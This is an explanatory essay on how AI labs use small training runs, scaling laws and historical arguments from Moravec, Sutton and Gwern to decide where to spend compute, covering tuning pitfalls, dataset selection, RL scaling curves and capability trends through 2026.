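Poor tuning can make the worse idea look better even when the curves never cross. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each model size. No scaling law appeared with 4 combinations. The law was too noisy to estimate with 16, visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73% chance with the larger one. If the new method gets good settings by chance and the old one doesn't, the difference in their results mostly reflects luck. Researchers can reduce this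 problem by trying more settings for both methods, which is practical at this scale because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip.

Research on optimizers, the rules for updating a model's parameters at each training step, shows how a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and many papers have claimed that some alternative trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care on models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. In one widely copied setup, adjusting AdamW's learning rate doubled its speed, so poor tuning could explain all of a claimed twofold speedup. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2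 billion parameters the speedup had shrunk to about 1.1 times.

Extrapolating that decline to full-size models is as risky as assuming that the advantage stays constant. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, used a variant of Muon, one of the alternatives in the study, so at least one lab with experience at scale thought a new optimizer was still useful at that size.

Stopping runs early to save compute is also risky. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as this happens. When the ArchSpace team compared learning rates, the one that won in the end had been behind until the final phase.

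Readers of published results often can't check any of this. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fit a quantified scaling law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 supply analysis code, and 17 provide scores or trained models. Most report no meaningful check of the law. Such details can change the conclusion. When Li and colleagues refitted their own data using only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the recommended balance between model size and data shifted substantially.

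Lourie and colleagues think results like this have made researchers too pessimistic about small models, and they blame the results on poor tuning. Li's team did tune the learning rate at each model size, so both teams can be right only if the settings that Li's team didn't search also matter.

### Picking the better dataset

The most direct evidence on small runs comes from choosing training data, because one group also trained the alternatives at the target size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) used about 820,000 H100 hours to train 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 datasets and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether results from the small models correctly predicted which dataset produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by ten multiple-choice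 benchmarks.

Experiments with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at the target size about 80% of the time. That is about 240 of the 300 possible pairs, where coin flips would get about 150 right. Each small run used roughly 2% of the compute of a run at the target size. Many of the wrong predictions were presumably between datasets of almost equal quality, where a mistake matters little, but they lower the score as much as serious ones do. However, the target models were only about seven times larger than the small ones, and a frontier lab has to extrapolate much further.

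The team also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A fitted curve can predict that two datasets will change places at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't, but it also magnifies the noise in each run, and here this apparently cancelled the benefit. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends cross often but found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. At the target size, the standard deviation in accuracy across repeat runs on the same data could be as high as 2 percentage points.

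The choice of test matters as much as the size of the model. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, researchers could use small models to rank the datasets with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their predictions were hardly better than chance until the models were as large as the target.

Some tests are more informative when scored with a finer measure than the number of correct answers. A small model that gets almost every programming problem wrong may still give the correct program a higher probability after training on one dataset than on another. Using that probability raised the share of right decisions on two coding tests from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics tests, decisions stayed near chance with either measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a better trade-off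 between compute and correct decisions than DataDecide's, using measures of how well a model predicts the text of an expert's solution.

DataDecide set the learning rate and batch size by a general formula instead of tuning them for each dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this common practice is less fair than it looks, because each dataset has its own best settings and a company will tune the final model to whichever dataset it picks. They compared a well-known dataset to a version with more of the duplicated text removed. The original won at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less duplication won at a slightly higher one.

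One way to compare datasets using small models is to train the models with a learning rate at least thirty times lower than usual. A training step affects the loss in two main ways. One effect is proportional to the learning rate and reflects how well the training text matches the test text. The other is proportional to the square of the learning rate and depends on the curvature of the loss. At a tiny learning rate the second effect almost disappears, and with it much of the interaction between the dataset and the training settings. The small models learn very little this way, but across 23 datasets, the ranking from 125-million-parameter models had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from fully tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

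That correlation concerns loss on one fixed collection of text, which is a weakness when a lab is choosing between datasets. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that two models with the same loss have about the same capabilities if both trained on the same data. This relationship doesn't hold when the training data differs, since a dataset can lower the loss just by resembling the test text. They therefore limit their method to changes in the model. A lab choosing data needs to test models on actual tasks, but those results are noisier, and small models often score near chance.

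### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve. In pre-training, loss falls slowly towards a floor. In RL, the usual measure is the share of problems that the model solves, which can't exceed 100% and often levels off well before that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve:

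R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share solved after C hours of chip time, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. A method can be better by climbing faster or by having a higher ceiling.

A short test can favor a method that improves quickly but has a low ceiling. For example, suppose two hypothetical methods start at 30% and have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 52% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and needs 4,000 hours. The first leads 46% to 38% after 2,000 hours but trails 52% to 58% after 16,000 hours.

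Khatri and colleagues found that small batches did better at first, but large ones overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling.

The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on mathematics problems. In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, then let the run continue to 100,000. The results closely followed the forecast. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours was also accurate at 45,000.

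These are good forecasts, but they're easier than the ones a pre-training ladder has to make. Each extends a run to between two and three times its length, with the same model and problems. A pre-training ladder has to predict the performance of a different, larger model, sometimes at thousands of times the scale. The S-curve can't yet do that. The larger model in the study passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which the smaller model's curve couldn't have predicted. Khatri and colleagues list laws that cover model size and pre-training compute as future work.

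They also found that the value of an improvement can depend on the rest of the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of their starting method from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error of about 0.02. But removing the extra precision from the finished recipe, which had several other improvements, hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model. A lab that tested the change in only one of these recipes could have misjudged it, either expecting too much after the first result or dropping it after the second.

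### When a result justifies moving compute

Even an accurate curve may not justify spending money differently. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, separates four claims that a study might support: that a method improves with more of some resource, that a certain component causes the improvement, that the method beats particular alternatives at the same cost, and that no feasible alternative is better. A fitted curve for one method supports only the first claim. A lab deciding between two projects needs the third, and experiments alone can almost never establish the fourth.

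Emadi designed a three-part test for when teams that build and run AI systems should act on a result. The study must score the answer the user would receive. It must not use information that the real system won't have, such as an answer key. And it must count all the costs the team would pay.

The first condition excludes many impressive results. Some studies generate a hundred answers to each question and count the question as solved if any of them is correct, although a user would get only one. Emadi gives an invented example of two systems with the same budget. The first system generates ten answers and picks one with a cheap selector, while the second generates six and uses a better selector. The first system's answers include a correct one 89% of the time, compared with 74% for the second. But the first system returns a correct answer only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the second.

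Emadi applies the test to a well-known 2025 paper by Snell and colleagues on whether to use compute for a larger model or for more attempts per question. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Snell's team adapted the search method to each question's difficulty. This took as little as a quarter of the compute to match the accuracy of a simpler approach, which generates many answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates best. For some questions, extra attempts by a small model also outperformed a model with 14 times as many parameters at equal total compute.

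The paper passes the first part of the test because it scores the single returned answer. For the second part, its main version sorts questions by difficulty using the answer key, but another version uses a trained scoring model, which a real system could also do. The result falls short on the third part. The researchers generated 2,048 answers per question to estimate difficulty and, as they acknowledge, didn't count the compute this took. They also don't itemise the compute used to train the scoring models.

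As a rough example, suppose the simpler approach generates 256 answers per question, the most in the paper's search experiments, and the adaptive one needs only 64. The adaptive approach then saves 192 answers per question, but estimating the question's difficulty takes more than ten times the compute saved. An estimate that uses less compute might leave a net saving, but someone would have to measure it. So the paper gives a good reason to study adaptive search, but not yet a reason for a company to cancel a larger model.

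A research director can ask similar questions about a ladder. Does the loss or benchmark in the small runs reflect what the final model is for? Did the team tune the method on the same test it reports? Does the comparison account for the work that went into tuning? The early claims for new optimizers fail on the last question because the researchers had put more work into tuning their own method than AdamW.

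### Which choices ladders can settle

Ladders work best for comparing variants of one recipe, such as a different learning rate, a different mix of layers, or a different balance between model size and data. Most of the old version's good settings carry over to the new one, and if the training text stays the same, a lower loss probably means a more capable model. The result is most trustworthy when the new version's lead is large compared with the forecasting error and stays steady from rung to rung.

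Even ArchSpace's tests were far smaller than frontier runs, which limits what they can show about frontier scale. Its largest test run took about 10^21 FLOP, and a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred thousand times larger. Companies can afford test runs at intermediate scales that academics can't, which is one reason experiments take so much of their R&D compute.

Methods that only work in large models are much harder to judge. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is one example. When Google researchers introduced it in 2022, it improved results only for models of around 100 billion parameters and often worsened them for smaller ones. A lab that stopped testing at 10 billion parameters would have rejected an idea that later became central to reasoning models. To find such a method, a lab has to fund a large experiment without encouraging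 results from smaller ones, based on a theoretical argument or a researcher's intuition.

Ladders also disadvantage methods that differ greatly from anything the lab has tuned before. ArchSpace lets researchers choose how thoroughly to tune a proposal. If the new architecture is close to an existing one, they can reuse its settings and train one model per rung, five in all. If it isn't, they need to try four to six model sizes at each rung and, in the platform's example, 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size. That takes 320 to 480 runs and 64 to 96 times as much compute. A fair test of an unfamiliar idea therefore takes far more compute than a fair test of a small change to the current method, and the lab has to commit that compute before it has any evidence that the idea works.

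## Why do many researchers treat scale as the most reliable source of progress?

Testing an unfamiliar method fairly takes so much compute that researchers want to know in advance which methods deserve a test. Many ask whether a method will keep improving as more compute becomes available, without new ideas. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports that researchers working on leading language models routinely ask whether an approach is "bitter lesson pilled" in this sense, and treat the answer as a sign of whether it is worth pursuing. The phrase refers to a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, but the underlying argument is much older.

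### Moravec and the million-fold shortage

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976) argued that AI was progressing slowly mainly because researchers' computers were about a million times too weak. He was then a doctoral student working on robot vision at Stanford, where his laboratory's computer took about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as picking out fine detail, to a picture of a million pixels. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations per second, making it 1.6 million times as fast as the computer. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can fire, gave a similar ratio.

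The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected cheap microprocessors to speed up the decline. He calculated that by 1986 a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a brain's. He compared researchers, who were spending years looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist, to engineers trying to design a perfect aeroplane from first principles without a decent engine. With enough power, he argued, even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can learn aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes that work.

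Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, apparently wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file from later that month whose name includes McCarthy's initials. McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also noted that by Moravec's figures, the old computer could fully process a picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should be able to show it.

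A slow computer can run the same program as a fast one and finish later, which is a good argument against the idea that computing power alone is sufficient. The argument is weaker when applied to research, because someone who waits two days for each picture can process fewer than 200 a year and will take a very long time to find out what is wrong with a program.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecast slipped from ten years to twenty. By the mid-1980s, he expected a $10,000 computer with the computing power of a brain in 2020 or 2030. The forecast slipped partly because nobody paid for the big machines he had imagined, and AI researchers' computers got cheaper but stayed at about the same speed for decades. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, to 10^14 operations per second.

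Moravec's later hardware forecast was fairly good. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of almost 10^15 operations per second, although it costs far more than the $1,000 he eventually predicted for about 2030. But he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, which is far less than it takes to train one in a few months. A machine that matched his figure for the brain would need more than 6,000 years to perform the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations of GPT-4's training.

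Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware researchers use. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether, in that case, funders should fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that cost the same. If human-level AI needs a million times the power of that computer, and the price of computing power halves every year, the hardware will be ready in year 20. Firing seven-eighths of the researchers and buying faster computers for the rest brings the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten people, each with a $10 million supercomputer, brings it forward to year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many advances depend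 on luck and a smaller group has fewer chances to get lucky.

Hanson replied that Moravec's example still lacked a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. AI companies still have no reliable formula for this, but they have moved towards fewer people with bigger computers. Moravec's example began with equal spending on staff and computers, whereas in the first half of 2025 Z.ai spent about 2.5 times as much on R&D compute as on staff.

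Hanson also thought that Moravec's evidence was selective. It came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need too much computing power, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to be limited by a lack of knowledge. Progress in fields that everyone believed were short of computing power is weak evidence about the rest of AI.

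### Sutton's four cases

Twenty-one years later, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from some of the same fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems containing expert knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

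Sutton attributes the pattern to the length of research projects. Researchers plan as if the available compute were fixed, so building in human knowledge seems like one of the few ways to improve a system. It works at first. But compute gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and a general method that can use the extra compute then overtakes the one built on human knowledge. By then, the researchers are attached to their approach and have often made it too complicated to benefit from more compute.

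This is advice about which methods to study, and Sutton names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. He doesn't tell labs to enlarge their existing systems. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that researchers still "need fancy algorithms", as long as those algorithms scale with computation.

Language has since become a better test than Sutton's original four cases, because the researchers Hanson described thought this kind of field was short of knowledge. General-purpose networks trained on huge amounts of text overtook hand-built systems there too. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said their success with language surprised him. The pattern therefore held in a field where its best-known advocate hadn't expected it to, which makes it much harder to dismiss as cherry-picked.

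Sutton's history still leaves out general, compute-hungry methods that failed. One is neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs in place of human experts. It is general, relies on search, and can absorb any amount of compute. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), once had high hopes for it but concluded that enlarging a standard network would have been a better use of the compute. Sutton's lesson is a good reason to be suspicious of hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't help a research director choose which of several scalable methods to fund.

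### Gwern's bet on larger networks

Two years earlier, Gwern had argued more specifically in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the transformer, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not designed it to do that.

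Gwern's essay explains why predicting text might lead to intelligence. A model with no knowledge needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning words and common phrases reduces it further. Later improvements are much smaller. Using the correct pronoun instead of guessing "he" or "she" at random saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average, although any reader would notice the wrong guesses. People can get down to about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that to close the remaining gap, models must learn things like logic, cause and effect, and other people's intentions, so the last small reductions require the most intelligence.

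The argument doesn't establish how much compute or text those last reductions will take. Gwern acknowledges this and says the theory hadn't convinced him before the results came in. He had expected returns to start to diminish by around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss still followed the forecast curve.

He also calculates that GPT-3 had roughly half the loss of GPT-2, but he compares a figure in bits with one in nats. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter, ignoring differences in the test text. The correction strengthens his argument, because it means the new abilities came with an even smaller improvement in prediction.

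Some of his forecasts were fairly accurate. In 2020 he imagined a much larger network, trained on text, images and video, as the core of an RL agent that practised thousands of tasks such as coding, and in 2025 he added a note that this had roughly happened. He also predicted correctly in 2022 that video and music generation would follow text. But in 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and in 2022 he thought large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He now calls the 2022 forecast about large companies his most important mistake.

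Two of Gwern's other forecasts are more relevant to the hypothesis itself. He expected adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, to stop working on the largest vision models. He also expected models to acquire continual learning naturally if developers kept training them during use. In later notes, he describes the first forecast as unproven and the second as well supported by research but not yet used in practice. Scale was supposed to solve both problems without special effort, so their persistence is evidence against the strongest version of his claim. The evidence is only mild because labs have not tried very hard to test either forecast.

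### Knowing the return before paying

History can suggest what kind of method to prefer, but an executive also wants to know what a particular training run will deliver. Under the 2022 formula, a run with ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, would lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86. The executive can decide whether that improvement is worth the price before paying for the run. During the run, engineers can compare the actual loss with the forecast, and a loss well above it suggests that something has gone wrong.

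A search for a new learning method offers neither advantage. After a year without results, researchers often can't tell whether they are a month from success or will never succeed.

Suppose a lab could use its compute either for a tenfold larger training run or for 20 exploratory projects, each with a 5% chance of finding a method that makes training 50 times as efficient. The chance that at least one project succeeds is 64%, and success would be worth much more than the larger run. But nobody knows that the chance is 5%. If it is 0.5%, all 20 projects will fail about nine times out of ten. A company that owes rent on its chips has good reason to prefer the smaller, more certain gain from scaling, which is why Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described scaling as a low-risk way for companies to invest.

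However, this certainty applies to a model's loss, and people buy models for their abilities. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at that size. He didn't know what a further 30% reduction in loss would bring, and he knew of no one who did. Executives who paid for the next models had a good forecast of the loss but only a general expectation that useful abilities would come with it. The argument explains why scaling is reliable, but a predictable return can still be poor, so it doesn't show that scaling is the best use of the money.

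### The capability record from 2024 to 2026

The general expectation has held so far. Companies have greatly increased their spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so the compute used to build any one model may not have grown as fast. Over the same period, capabilities have improved quickly on two widely used measures.

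Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index by giving each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, choosing the numbers that best reproduce all the scores. This puts models that never took the same tests on one scale. The points have no natural unit, and a model with twice the score is not twice as capable, but the index shows the rate of change well. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) then reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

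The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's time horizon. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, as METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

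Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months. METR's own estimate of about 3.6 months is more trustworthy because the simple calculation compares different sets of tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert 27 hours, which doesn't mean that someone can safely leave it to work alone for that long.

Both measures probably overstate progress on ordinary work somewhat. Karpathy's review of 2025, reproduced on the personal site hsu.cy (2025), notes that benchmarks nearly always have answers that a computer can check. RL works best on such tasks, and labs can easily train models on problems very similar to those in the tests. But this can't account for most of the measured progress, because AI systems have also solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, and no lab could have trained a model on their solutions.

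A more serious objection is that the record can't isolate the effect of compute. Between 2024 and 2026, labs enlarged pre-training, added long RL runs, improved their data and changed their methods at the same time. Karpathy's review attributes most of the progress in 2025 to longer RL runs on models of about the same size, and Anthropic's disclosures about its 2026 models suggest that the frontier can advance without record-sized training runs. The record shows that the combination of these changes works. Researchers have tried to separate the contributions of compute and methods, but neither of these measures can do so.

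Defenders of scaling can reply that RL uses compute too, so a longer RL run is another form of scaling. They can also point out that labs needed a lot of compute to discover other improvements, such as chain-of-thought prompting, and confirm that they worked. Gwern noticed something similar when he reread older papers. Some had the right idea, such as training one model on both text and images, but their authors lacked the data and compute to make it work, and other researchers got better results by slightly improving a conventional network.

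This reply is largely right, but it defends a different claim from the original one. If labs need compute to find and test new methods, they should have large research budgets, but it doesn't follow that they should spend those budgets on a larger final training run.

### Do language models follow Sutton's lesson?

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify ever-larger language models, but Sutton has serious doubts about these models. He told Patel in 2025 that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of human text and then be outperformed by systems that learn from their own experience, which would make language models another example of the mistake his essay describes. In 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example, because learning from the internet allowed enormous scaling before the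 supply of text began to limit it.

His deeper objection is that a model trained to imitate text gets no feedback on whether it is right. It learns what a person said in a situation, whereas an animal does something and sees what happens. A language model's parameters also stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn when something unexpected happens. Synthetic data doesn't solve this, in his view, because any program that generates it is tiny compared with the real world. His colleague Khurram Javed adds that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. They now have a financial interest in this view, although Sutton held it long before.

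Patel, in *Thoughts on Sutton* (2025), answers that imitation and learning from experience complement each other. A model with random parameters will essentially never solve a difficult mathematics problem, so RL has no success to reinforce. A model that has first learned from human text gets some answers right, and RL can build on those. Sutton responded in the interview that people could always have started with human knowledge in this way, but that in practice it had always turned out badly because they became committed to it.

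Patel's best example is mathematics, where language models trained with RL had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, while an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. Results since then fit both views. Models have improved well beyond what imitation alone seemed likely to achieve, but the clearest gains are still in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result.

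Other answers accept part of the criticism. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy agrees that language models depend on human choices at every stage, and thinks the field may be doing too little exploration. But he doubts that AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch, is a good guide to problems without fixed rules. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a system can learn continually, for instance by keeping notes, even if the language model inside it doesn't. Javed himself mentions a partial exception to fixed parameters, which is that the software company Cursor updates its code-completion model using data from its users.

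Both sides of this dispute want to use more compute for learning. They disagree about whether human text is a useful starting point or an obstacle to further progress. Past results can't settle that, because no earlier method could learn from most of the internet. Sutton himself told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not hold for the next 70 years.

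### Planning for compute that hasn't arrived yet

Sutton's point about timing is useful whether or not he is right about language models. Suppose a general method will overtake a hand-tuned one at five times today's compute. If computing prices fell tenfold every five years, the rate Moravec observed in 1976, a researcher on a fixed budget would wait about three and a half years for that much compute. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the wait would be about a year and a half, and a two-year project on the hand-tuned method would finish after the general method had overtaken it.

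This calculation depends on compute continuing to grow. Sutton assumed that growth would come from falling prices, which benefit everyone, but much of the recent growth has come from companies spending more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year through 2027 if it reaches 12 gigawatts, which is a plausible reading of the company's internal forecast. At that rate, the wait would be about 21 months. If investors stopped paying for larger data centres, the wait could return to several years, and a hand-tuned method would again be a sensible choice for many projects.

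As long as compute grows this quickly, researchers have a strong reason to prefer methods that improve with it, as do labs to own enough of it to find out which methods do. They have much less reason to assume that the scalable method they already use is better than one nobody has tried at scale.

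## What can a scaling trend not tell a planner?

A lab that prefers methods that improve with compute still has to decide how to use that compute. For about two years, the best-known scaling law was misleading on this question, and as a result labs trained several of the largest language models of the time on too little text.

### How a good fit gave bad advice

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In their fits, the amount of text a model needed grew only as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with a hundred times the compute would use about 3.5 times as much text and make the model about 29 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and text should grow at the same rate, so the same developer should make both ten times as large.

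DeepMind researchers tested this by training a model called Chinchilla and comparing it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, but it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, compared with 60% for Gopher. It also took a quarter as much compute to run.

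The 2022 formula shows how much compute the old advice wasted. It gives Gopher a total loss of 1.99, including 0.05 from the model's limited size and 0.25 from its limited training text. A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a third of Gopher's compute.

Researchers could not have found this mistake by checking that the curve was smooth. If every model on a curve is trained on too little text for its size, the loss still falls steadily as compute grows, but it stays higher than necessary.

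Later researchers attributed the disagreement mostly to the smallest models in the 2020 experiments. According to Lourie and colleagues, a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues traced it to three choices: how to count parameters, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size.

The way parameters are counted can change how fast the best model size seems to grow. Suppose a small model has 10 million parameters in its main layers and 25 million in the table that turns tokens into numbers, while a large model has 1,000 million and 100 million. The large model is 100 times the size of the small one without the table but only about 31 times with it, so leaving the table out makes the growth look faster than it is. In Lourie and colleagues' own experiments, however, the way of counting made little difference and tuning mattered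 far more.

The correction came from better experiments and was itself a scaling law, which is a good defence of the research programme. But it was little help to developers who had already trained their models. The original formula was much less reliable for deciding how to divide a budget than for predicting that more compute would lower the loss.

### GPT-4.5 and the value of a lower loss

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model's technical improvements as consistent with scaling laws, but the news site Transformer reported that many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the site he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

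Anthropic's capability index helps explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists GPT-4.5 with a lower loss than the older GPT-4o, 0.876 against 0.904, and a score ten points higher. So the larger pre-training run did produce a more capable model. But o1, with the same loss as GPT-4o and much more RL, scored higher than GPT-4.5 and was already on sale when GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI could have forecast GPT-4.5's loss perfectly without learning that another use of compute would give a better product.

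The comparison is also unfair to pre-training, because GPT-4.5 did not get the kind of RL that turned GPT-4o's successors into reasoning models. A fair test would give the small and large models the same RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. So although GPT-4.5 is good evidence that a lower loss may not sell, it is weak evidence that a lower loss isn't worth having.

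Performance on individual tasks is harder to forecast than overall capability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found performance predictable from loss. Performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

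Even the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one dataset looked better than another when the team measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

The 39% figure depends partly on how researchers ran the experiments. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that shared ten tasks, scores on a common-sense test rose smoothly in one study and went up and down in the other. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study, because its models had very similar losses, but showed one in the other, where the losses varied more. Better experiments might make more tasks predictable.

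These results are compatible with the evidence that two models with the same loss and training data have about the same abilities, which the 2026 work on small models relies on. If every model with a loss of 2.0 fails a certain test and every model with a loss of 1.9 passes it, models with equal losses have equal abilities, but experiments on models with losses above 2.0 would not reveal the coming change.

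An average can hide further differences. Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 transformers for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) and found that performance gaps between kinds of test material changed in different ways as compute grew. A company whose customers speak a less common dialect, for instance, can't assume that those customers will get the average improvement.

Planners would benefit more from a forecast of the finished model's performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) sets out to estimate the benchmark score a developer can expect to reach, with high probability, after post-training a model with a given pre-training budget. Such an estimate includes gains from post-training, like those that made o1 better than GPT-4o, but it has to be updated as post-training methods improve.

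### Abilities that nobody named in advance

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often make together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law when compute grows. An experiment could refute it by finding that loss stops falling. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment could refute this, because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when, and can always say that the next model will do what the current one can't.

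The weak hypothesis is therefore testable, but it has little practical interest on its own, because only the strong hypothesis predicts the new abilities that companies are paying for.

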